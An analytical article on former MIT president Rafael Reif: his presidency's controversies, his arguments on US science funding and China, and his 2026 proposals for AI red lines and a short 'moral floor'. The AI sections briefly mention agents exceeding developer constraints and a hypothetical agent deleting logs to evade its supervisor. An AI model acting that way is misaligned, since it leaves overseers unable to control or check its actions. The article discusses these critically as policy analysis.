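In 2016 MIT launched The Engine, a venture fund for "tough tech", meaning physical products based on new science or engineering. A software company can often start selling after a few months of programming, but a company with a new kind of battery has to make the chemistry work in a laboratory, then build a prototype and a pilot plant, before it can find out whether customers will pay.

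Most venture capital (VC) funds aim to return their investors' money within about ten years. An investor who wants 25% a year needs a company to triple in value if it sells after five years, but to grow almost fifteenfold if it sells after 12. Reif called the resulting lack of funding a market failure. "There was no VC money for them," he told Dizikes. He proposed "patient capital", money from investors who can wait longer for a return.

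Reif overstated the shortage of investment, since venture firms had put billions of dollars into clean energy around 2008. But they lost much of it and became wary, which supports his view that the usual kind of fund suited such companies badly. The Engine also gave start-ups access to laboratories and equipment, so they did not have to buy their own. One of its early investments was Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spin-off that raised more than $1.8 billion in 2021.

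By 2022 The Engine controlled more than $670 million, enough to fund many companies through their first years but not to build many factories. Reif later proposed a federal investment corporation that would work on a larger scale.

Reif also ran a campaign that raised $6.2 billion. In 2018 he opened MIT.nano, a shared building for research on very small structures and devices.

### Aaron Swartz

The first serious dispute of Reif's presidency began before he took office. In September 2010, Aaron Swartz, a programmer who campaigned for free access to information, began using MIT's network to download millions of articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. He eventually did this through a laptop he had hidden in a wiring closet. Police arrested him in January 2011, and federal prosecutors charged him that July. JSTOR settled with him and said it had no interest in a prosecution.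 MIT stayed neutral and made no public statement for or against him.

MIT adopted that position when Hockfield was president and Reif was provost. Reif kept to it during his first six months as president, while prosecutors raised the number of felony charges to 13. Swartz died by suicide on 11 January 2013, before his trial.

Within days Reif asked Hal Abelson, an MIT computer scientist and a supporter of open access, to review what MIT had done. Abelson's panel reported in July 2013 that MIT had not singled Swartz out or asked for federal charges, a jail sentence or any other punishment. But it criticised MIT for paying little attention to who Swartz was, the problems with the computer crime law he was charged under, or the severity of the prosecution. The panel also thought MIT had missed a chance to lead on questions it knew more about than almost anyone.

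Reif responded that MIT's decisions had been "reasonable, appropriate and made in good faith". The panel's evidence supports good faith, but its judgement of whether the decisions were reasonable was less generous than Reif's. It described an institution that followed its usual procedures without considering whether they suited the case. Swartz's father, Robert, disputed that MIT had even been neutral, arguing that it had helped the prosecutors more readily than the defence. Reif deserves credit for appointing a reviewer with some sympathy for Swartz's cause and for publishing the criticism.

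### Saudi Arabia

In March 2018, Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, visited MIT. That October, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. One of the men suspected of taking part had come to MIT in the prince's entourage.

Reif asked Richard Lester, the associate provost for international activities, to review MIT's Saudi programmes. Lester found no compelling reason to end them and recommended letting individual researchers decide whether to continue. Some students wanted MIT to cut its ties, but in February 2019 Reif decided to keep them. He wrote that he had "great respect" for his opponents but believed that spreading knowledge and access to higher education was the surest route to social progress in Saudi Arabia.

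His argument is strongest for projects like the Ibn Khaldun Fellowship, which brings Saudi women with doctorates to MIT. It is weaker for research that the state oil company funds, because the government gains useful technology and a respected partner whether or not Saudi society becomes more open. Reif seems to have recognised that MIT needed firmer rules. The same month, he asked Lester and the faculty chair, Susan Silbey, to form a committee on principles for working abroad, according to MIT's *September 18, 2019 Faculty Meeting* (2019).

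### Jeffrey Epstein's gifts

The financier Jeffrey Epstein pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to two felonies, including procuring a minor for prostitution, and served 13 months in jail. Federal authorities arrested him again in July 2019 on sex-trafficking charges, and he died in custody the next month. On 22 August, Reif disclosed in *Jeffrey Epstein and MIT* (2019) that MIT had accepted about $800,000 from Epstein's foundations, and he apologised.

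In September, after *The New Yorker* published more details, Joi Ito resigned as director of the MIT Media Lab, a centre for research on technology and design. The Corporation's Executive Committee hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 59 people and reviewed more than 610,000 emails and other documents. Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020), in *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, counted ten gifts worth $850,000:

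| Year | Gifts | Total | Recipient |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2002 | 1 | $100,000 | Marvin Minsky, Media Lab |
| 2012 | 2 | $100,000 | Seth Lloyd, mechanical engineering |
| 2013–2017 | 6 | $525,000 | Media Lab |
| 2017 | 1 | $125,000 | Seth Lloyd |

In 2012, Lloyd deliberately concealed from MIT that his donor, Jeffrey Epstein, was a convicted sex offender. Staff prepared a standard thank-you letter for one of Epstein's gifts, and Reif signed it on 16 August 2012, six weeks into his presidency. Reif said he did not recognise the name and signed several hundred such letters a year. The investigators found no evidence that anyone involved in sending the letter knew about Epstein's record, according to MIT News' *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*.

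Three vice presidents had known about Epstein's donations since 2013: Gregory Morgan, the general counsel; Jeffrey Newton, who ran fundraising; and Israel Ruiz, the treasurer. Newton at first wanted to return Epstein's gift to the Media Lab, but Ito pressed him to keep it. The three men agreed to take Epstein's money if the gifts were small, anonymous and unpublicised, so that he could not use MIT to repair his reputation. But in December 2014 Ruiz told Ito that MIT could accept anything below $10 million.

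Epstein ignored the ban on publicity. He also visited the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017 without the senior administration's knowledge. Employees' warnings against the relationship had no effect until late 2017. Braceras and colleagues found that the vice presidents had broken no law or MIT policy and had acted in good faith, but had made serious errors of judgement.

What Reif knew is harder to establish. Ruiz recalled raising Epstein's gifts at a retreat of the senior team in January 2015, and he emailed Ito that evening offering to share the views of Reif and others. Ruiz later told the investigators that he did not remember Reif speaking. That April, Reif wrote "Epstein – Joi Ito" on his agenda for another senior meeting. In August 2019, when Ruiz reminded him that the team had discussed the gifts, Reif replied, "I remember the STM [senior team meeting] conversations".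 He added that he thought Ito had already taken the money by then and that his own memory was probably faulty. Later that month, Reif wrote that he did not remember anyone saying what Epstein's crimes were.

Before the investigation ended, Reif told the MIT community about the thank-you letter and about at least one senior meeting where colleagues had discussed the gifts in his presence (Reif, 2019, *Preliminary fact-finding about MIT and Jeffrey Epstein*).

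Braceras and colleagues concluded that Reif had no role in approving the gifts and did not know about them at the time. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes further than the emails and the agenda justify. The evidence better fits the more careful wording of the Executive Committee of the MIT Corporation, which said that Reif had "little knowledge" of Epstein's background and crimes, and too little information to see that he should step in.

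A stronger criticism of Reif is that MIT had no policy on controversial donors. Its gift committee considered drafts in 2012, 2013 and 2014, and the senior team discussed another in 2018, but MIT adopted none of them. The vice presidents improvised because Reif's administration had given them no rules to follow.

Many people at MIT protested before the findings came out. More than 200 joined the rally on 13 September 2019, and some marched to Reif's office to demand his resignation. Five days later, about 315 professors attended a faculty meeting on MIT's ties to Epstein. According to The Tech's *President Reif addresses ties between MIT and Epstein at faculty meeting* (2019), the biologist Angelika Amon told him, "In my view, President Reif, the buck stops with you." She asked him to resign. More than 60 people had signed a letter from senior women on the faculty objecting to treating the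 affair as only a question of money and procedure. Yossi Sheffi, who directed MIT's logistics centre, defended the administration and said that it had done nothing illegal.

Reif asked Amon to reserve judgement until the investigators had finished. In his remarks that day, which MIT published with the minutes, he said he had made mistakes of judgement and accepted that MIT had "a culture problem" as well as a flawed process. Women at MIT had told him that the affair was only the latest sign of how little MIT valued them.

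Some professors also questioned Goodwin Procter's earlier connections with MIT. Reif and Ruiz both sat on the Executive Committee but took no part in its handling of the inquiry. The committee brought in a second law firm, Paul Weiss, which had never worked for MIT, and it agreed with the findings. The committee then declared its full confidence in Reif, who remained president.

When the findings came out in January 2020, Reif wrote in *Learning from the facts and taking action* (2020) that he wished the vice presidents had "simply put a stop to the Epstein funding". By then Newton and Morgan had left the senior team, and Ruiz had given notice in December. Reif put Lloyd on leave, added a temporary review of larger gifts, and ordered work on protecting whistleblowers and on guidelines on dangerous visitors. Two committees were already drafting permanent rules for gifts and outside partnerships.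 MIT pledged $850,000 to charities for survivors of sexual abuse.

### Foreign students and Gang Chen

Reif clashed repeatedly with the first Trump administration over immigration. He spoke out against its 2017 ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries, and MIT filed a brief against ending the programme that protected people brought to the United States illegally as children.

The sharpest conflict came during the pandemic. Foreign students normally cannot take all their classes online and keep their visas, but in March 2020 the government suspended that limit. On 6 July it announced that students whose universities taught entirely online in the autumn would have to leave the country or transfer. Harvard and MIT sued two days later. They argued that the government had given no reasoned explanation, had ignored universities' reliance on the earlier exemption, and had skipped the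 public consultation that federal law requires. The government withdrew the policy on 14 July, before the judge could rule, so there was no judgment that would bind a later administration.

Reif's defence of Gang Chen took much longer. Chen, a Chinese-born professor of mechanical engineering, studied how heat moves through materials. Federal agents stopped him at Boston's airport in January 2020 and arrested him a year later under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage. Prosecutors charged him with hiding Chinese connections from the Department of Energy, which had funded his research, and with failing to report a foreign bank account, but they did not accuse him of spying.

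The prosecutors said that Chen had received about $29 million in foreign funding, including $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. Within days, Reif said publicly that the Shenzhen money supported an agreement with MIT's mechanical engineering department, not with Chen personally. MIT also paid for Chen's lawyers, even though the university relied on federal research money.

In January 2022 the government dropped the case, saying it could no longer prove the charges at trial. "Gang did not commit any of the offenses he was charged with," said his lawyer, Robert Fisher. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative the following month. Chen told Dizikes that Reif "really paid tremendous attention" to his case.

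Reif thought some Chinese partnerships carried risks. In 2019 MIT stopped accepting new work with the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE and began an extra review of projects involving China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. A faculty group led by Lester and the political scientist Lily Tsai developed this approach in *University Engagement with China*, published in November 2022. The group recommended that MIT continue open research with Chinese colleagues where both sides benefited, but examine each proposal for risks to national security, the economy and human rights. It advised MIT to turn down projects whose risks it could not manage, even legal ones. The group also wanted MIT to keep admitting Chinese students and to protect people of Chinese origin from blanket suspicion.

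This case-by-case approach is harder for MIT than banning such partnerships or allowing them all, because someone has to judge how basic research might be used years later, often with little information about the partner. But a ban would have cut MIT off from some of the world's best scientists.

### Succession

In February 2022 Reif announced that he would step down at the end of the year, take a sabbatical and return to EECS. The Corporation elected Sally Kornbluth in October. Kornbluth, a cell biologist, had been provost of Duke University since 2014, so MIT had again chosen a president from outside the institute. She took office on 1 January 2023.

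## Return to the faculty and public arguments, 2023–2026

After a sabbatical, Reif returned to EECS, where he is the Ray and Maria Stata Professor. Since 2025 he has argued in essays and interviews about how the United States should fund science and respond to China, and in 2026 he published two articles on setting limits for AI.

Reif also sits on company and policy boards. In September 2026, TSMC's *Board Structure* listed him among seven independent directors on the chipmaker's ten-member board. According to TSMC's 2022 annual report, shareholders first elected him in July 2021, when he was still president of MIT. His current term runs to June 2027. He also co-chairs a technical advisory board at Applied Materials, which sells chipmaking equipment. He is a director of the Council on Foreign Relations, the Waverley Street Foundation and Engine No. 1, a company separate from MIT's The Engine.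 He is also a trustee of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Massachusetts General Hospital. In July 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations introduced him as a board member of the World Economic Forum and the Broad Institute. TSMC's list of his current posts includes neither, so he may have left those boards.

### Chips, China and the TSMC seat

The US government restricts exports to China of the most advanced AI processors and the equipment for making them. In *America's Coming Brain Drain* (2025), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Reif called this approach "ultimately futile", arguing that China would sooner or later invent its way around any obstacle. He cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a high-quality AI model without the huge number of top-end chips that people thought it would need.

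The DeepSeek example does not support so strong a conclusion. It showed that good engineering could make up for some missing chips, but not that chips no longer mattered. In his second essay for the magazine, *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (2026), Reif acknowledged that China still could not manufacture leading-edge chips for training the most advanced models. A supporter of export controls could accept "sooner or later" but argue that a delay of several years is worthwhile, a possibility Reif does not consider.

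His board seat matters because both TSMC and Applied Materials could sell more to China if Washington lifted the controls. In NPR's *Former MIT president says the US is losing the innovation race* (2026), he described TSMC's role and said that America "actually needs Taiwan", along with Japan and the Netherlands, to dominate the chip industry, but did not mention that he was a TSMC director. The author notes on both essays give only his MIT titles, although in the second he criticises the government for taking a stake in Intel, a TSMC competitor. His main proposals, on research and immigration, would bring TSMC little direct benefit, and he knows the industry well. Still, readers deciding how far to trust him on export controls should have been told about the seat.

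### Research and talent

Reif thinks the United States cannot hold China back, so he wants it to innovate faster. The two essays make the same argument for how to do that, starting with basic research, which aims to expand knowledge without a particular product in view. Companies mostly fund work that fits their product plans, so he looks to universities for discoveries that start new industries. He cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis that credited government support for non-defence research and development with at least a fifth of US business productivity growth since the Second World War. Yet research and development has fallen from more than 10% of the federal budget in the mid-1960s to about 3%.

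In 2023 the United States spent $78 billion on basic research in university and government laboratories, and China spent $57 billion. The Chinese figure is adjusted for purchasing power and would be smaller at market exchange rates. The trend matters more to Reif's case than the gap. China's spending had nearly quadrupled in ten years, growing about 15% a year. If that growth continued and US spending stayed flat, China would pass the United States in 2026. China's draft budget for that year raised central government spending on basic research by 16.3%.

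Reif's other main figure, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, is that China leads in high-quality research in 66 of 74 strategically significant technologies. Asia Times reported that the count covered 2020–24 and that the United States led in the other eight, including quantum computing. The institute counts each country's papers among the 10% most cited in a field over five years. Its publication, The Strategist, explains that this measures research intensity as an indicator of future strength, not a country's current level of technology. In the update for 2021–25, China led in 69 technologies.

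Reif describes the measure correctly, but he also uses it to support his claim that China is "poised to lead" in developing emerging technologies. That connection can be loose. In chips, for example, China publishes a great deal but still cannot make the best ones. His Nature Index figures, which show Chinese universities going from one of the top ten places in 2016 to nine in 2025, also count publications, so they add little independent evidence about products.

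In 2025 Reif warned that President Trump's proposed budget would cut the National Institutes of Health by about 40% and the National Science Foundation by 57%. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Higher Education Webinar* (2025) that two more years of cuts on that scale would make the decline irreversible. Congress then restored the money, but Reif told NPR the following April that this was still only "treading water" when China was spending more each year. Even after the administration had to reinstate thousands of grants it had frozen or cancelled, $1.4 billion of research projects remained disrupted. That is serious for the laboratories involved, but it equals only about 2% of one year's federal spending on academic research.

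In NPR's *Former MIT President Says Trump's Immigration Policies Are Hurting Innovation* (2025), Reif addressed whether rich universities could pay for the research themselves. He said public funding for academic research came to about $60 billion a year, while all US university endowments together paid out about $30 billion, half of it for financial aid. In the webinar, he proposed that universities, state governments, companies and donors contribute to emergency funds in each state to keep laboratories open for one to three years. He knew of no state that had tried this. By August 2026 he sounded less hopeful. He told The Boston Globe, in *MIT’s Ex-President Says Universities Need a Better message* (2026), that states did not have the money to replace federal funding and that universities would have to shrink.

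In the second part of his argument, Reif calls for visa rules that let foreign students come to the United States and then work there. In 2022 China awarded more than 53,000 doctorates in science and engineering, while US institutions awarded fewer than 45,000. Relative to population, the United States still produced over three times as many. But international students have earned 38% of American doctorates in these fields over the past 20 years, and without that share the 2022 total would have been nearer 28,000. More than three-quarters of Chinese students who earn doctorates in the United States intend to stay.

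His evidence that scientists are already leaving is mixed. Three-quarters of the US researchers who answered a *Nature* poll said only that they were considering it. CNN counted at least 85 researchers who had left for Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, a small number for a country that trains tens of thousands of scientists a year, though some were leaders in their fields. *The Economist* found a larger change among researchers at a leading AI conference who had earned their first degrees in China. The share who had stayed in China rose from a third in 2019 to more than two-thirds in 2025. Much of that shift came before Trump's second term, so China's own attractions probably explain a good part of it.

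NPR's Scott Detrow asked Reif, who had come from Venezuela as a graduate student, whether he would advise a young Venezuelan engineer to do the same. Reif said he hoped the government would change course. If it did not, and the system had been dismantled in three years' time, he asked, "how could I recommend someone to come here?"

### Patient capital and a government corporation

Reif argues that research and talent are not enough if other countries end up manufacturing the results. His example is A123, which came out of an MIT laboratory in 2001 and was the first company to sell an improved type of lithium-ion battery for electric vehicles. It went bankrupt in 2012, and a Chinese car parts company bought it. Reif blames a shortage of patient capital, but he also says that the American market for electric cars was too small for A123 to make a profit, and more money would only have postponed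 that problem.

The corporation he proposed in 2026 would try to supply both. Congress would create it as an independent federal body with a public mission and its own revenue, like the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exporters when private lenders will not. It would offer investments, loans and loan guarantees to start-ups for prototypes, first factories and expansion. It could also arrange for the government to commit in advance to buying a set amount of a product, which would have addressed A123's difficulty more directly than a loan. When a technology could not be made in the United States, the corporation would try to place production with an ally.

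Reif wants the corporation to invest like a venture capital fund and expect many failures. If it put $50 million into each of ten companies and seven failed completely, the other three would have to return about $167 million each for it to break even. Loans cannot produce gains that large. In 2010 the Department of Energy lent Tesla $465 million, which Tesla repaid with interest three years later, but the interest on one successful loan covers the losses on few failed ones. To cover its own costs, the corporation would probably have to own shares in the companies it funds.

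Reif criticises the Trump administration for taking stakes in companies. He warns that a government that both owns and regulates a company has a conflict of interest, and that firms may come to depend on political connections. His proposed corporation raises a similar difficulty, because it would invest in start-ups while helping them through federal and state regulation. Its independence would reduce the conflict, but Reif does not explain in the essay how it would manage the remaining conflict.

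Politics could also steer the money towards favoured regions or industries, or cut it off. As an example of lost funding, Reif cites Sublime Systems, a start-up from The Engine with a cleaner way to make cement. It received an $87 million federal grant in 2024, but the Department of Energy cancelled the grant in October 2025, and Sublime paused construction of its first factory. To prevent such interference, Reif proposes a board of business leaders, investors and academics whose fixed terms would not follow the political calendar.

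A board like that would help with day-to-day decisions, since a new energy secretary could no longer cancel a grant alone. It would offer less protection from Congress. Reif says Congress never fully provided the $200 billion that the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act authorised for research and for workforce and economic development. Fixed terms would also offer little protection if a president could dismiss the board early, and Reif does not address that possibility.

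The precedents Reif cites are encouraging, but they were easier cases. During the Second World War, a federal corporation created a synthetic rubber industry after Japan cut off supplies of natural rubber, and Operation Warp Speed accelerated vaccines during the pandemic. In both cases, the government knew what it needed and was ready to buy it. Reif's corporation would have to choose among technologies whose uses are still uncertain. He acknowledges that China's experience shows the risk. Local governments there have backed so many companies in favoured industries that overproduction has driven down prices.

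### Making the case to the public

Reif thinks university leaders have kept too quiet about the cuts. In August 2026 he told The Boston Globe that they were "hiding under the table to protect themselves", though he admitted that this was easy to say for someone no longer in the job. He was responding partly to *Science: A New Golden Age*, a Trump administration report that praised basic science but called for a new way of funding it. Reif could not tell from the report where the research was meant to happen. He added that companies and national laboratories don't have students, so moving research out of universities would also mean finding another way to train scientists.

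In the webinar Reif said that universities had been wrong to cancel conservative speakers and to ask job applicants for statements of commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. He hoped to settle research funding separately from these disputes. A year later he said that unsympathetic audiences had responded to his talks with complaints about tuition and campus politics, but had never disputed his claims about China. Figures on Chinese research do not address those complaints, which are about whether universities deserve public trust.

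### Red lines and a three-month panel

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Reif responded in The Boston Globe with *Transformative AI has arrived. It demands urgent global action* (2026). He expected American and Chinese competitors to match Mythos soon. He told those who thought the risks were overstated that later models would be more capable, whatever Mythos's limits.

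He called for three efforts at the same time. The most urgent was talks between the US and Chinese governments to agree on places where neither country would ever use AI. Academic and industry experts from both countries would also meet informally to work out technical recommendations and build trust. A US panel from industry, research laboratories and universities would have a short deadline, perhaps three months, to advise Congress on protecting the country while keeping its ability to "advance and lead in AI". All three groups would then meet at least once a year.

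Reif did not name any red lines, which makes it hard to judge how difficult agreement would be. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be much easier to agree on than a limit on how capable models may become.

In the following weeks, Washington acted on AI in ways other than the panel Reif had asked for. By June, Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary evaluation of the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Two members of Congress had also released a 269-page draft of an AI safety bill.

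### A "moral floor" for AI

Reif's second article appeared in The Boston Globe in September 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations republished it. In *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, he complained that the rules for AI fill long documents that few people read. He proposed that every country developing AI accept a "moral floor", a list of rules short enough to memorise. His five examples were that humans must keep ultimate authority over AI, and that AI must not evade human oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable.

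By Reif's own standard, the list should contain only what is always forbidden. He would leave behaviour that is sometimes acceptable, such as AI systems working together, to a human supervisor. "Do not cause harm" does not meet that standard. Reif mentions that AI already screens job applications and trades in financial markets, where rejected applicants and people on the losing side of a trade may end up worse off. If harm includes all such losses, the rule forbids ordinary work. If it covers only wrongful harm, somebody has to decide which harms are wrongful, and the rule would need to be longer to include the answer.

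"Do not deceive" also has problems. An AI system that helps a woman hide her address from a violent partner may have to deceive him to keep her safe. The rule on oversight works better, because an agent that deletes its logs so that its supervisor cannot check them has plainly broken it, and few jobs would require an exception.

Writers on AI safety have long worried about simple instructions. *Religion, the constitutional tradition, and AI alignment* (Su, 2026) opens with a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine receives one. In a common version, people tell it to make paperclips and it consumes everything else to do so. Reif's rules avoid part of this danger because most are prohibitions, which a machine can obey by doing nothing. But nobody wants a system that refuses every request, so developers still have to decide how much risk of harm to accept.

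Anthropic takes a different approach in its 84-page constitution for its Claude models, which Sibarium (2026) describes in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, an article for The Washington Free Beacon. The constitution relies mainly on judgement, on the grounds that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", but it keeps a few absolute bans, including one on creating bioweapons. That ban is short and clear because it names a particular act. A moral floor made up of such bans could work, but it would leave out most of the harm that worries Reif.

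Reif still has a good reason to want a short list. He is writing for the public as much as for developers, and he wants ordinary people to be able to recognise a violation and object to it, which an 84-page document does not allow. He also accepts that his list could not replace technical work or regulation, just as the commandments did not replace centuries of religious case law.

Enforcement is the larger problem. Reif writes that developers could train all of his principles into a model and that models already include most of them, but that cultural consensus is missing. He then concedes that AI agents "do not always stay within the constraints imposed by developers". If models already trained on most of these principles still break their constraints, agreement on the wording will not make them comply. He asks the leading AI companies to make this a joint priority and cites as an example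 Project Glasswing, in which technology companies cooperate to fix software vulnerabilities.

MIT News noted the article, but no one seems to have published a reply. As of early December 2026, the article appears to be Reif's latest published statement on AI.

### Competing with China and agreeing limits

Reif calls China the United States' "greatest geopolitical rival" in his 2026 essay and proposes no cooperation with it in either of the two essays. In the 2025 webinar, Kenneth Oye, an MIT political scientist, agreed with Reif about research but pointed out that the two countries also shared interests in areas such as climate change and pandemics. He added that framing everything as competition left little room to discuss those interests.

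Reif replied that the Chinese were "definitely not" enemies. "They are just competitors," he said, and noted that MIT both competes and collaborates with Harvard. He suggested that academics from both countries first discuss how to keep AI and gene editing out of dangerous hands, before governments took on harder subjects such as Taiwan. By the following April, he wanted urgent talks between the governments as well.

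The two aims are compatible when the limits cover particular uses. For example, both countries could refuse to help terrorists build weapons and still compete to make the best models. The aims conflict when a limit would slow development, because each side would worry that the other was cheating. MIT and Harvard are subject to the same courts and have no armies, so their example is little help in that case. Reif recognises that the two governments don't trust each other, but he does not say how either would check that the other was complying, or whether the United States should accept a safety limit that would end its lead.

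Events since then have favoured the modest version of his idea. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. Later that September, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington but reached no formal agreement on AI, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*. US officials had announced plans for a line the two governments could use to contact each other about AI incidents. By November the two countries were moving ahead with that line and with a formal dialogue, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). The dialogue gives them somewhere to negotiate the red lines Reif wants, while the incident line would be useful mainly after something had gone wrong.
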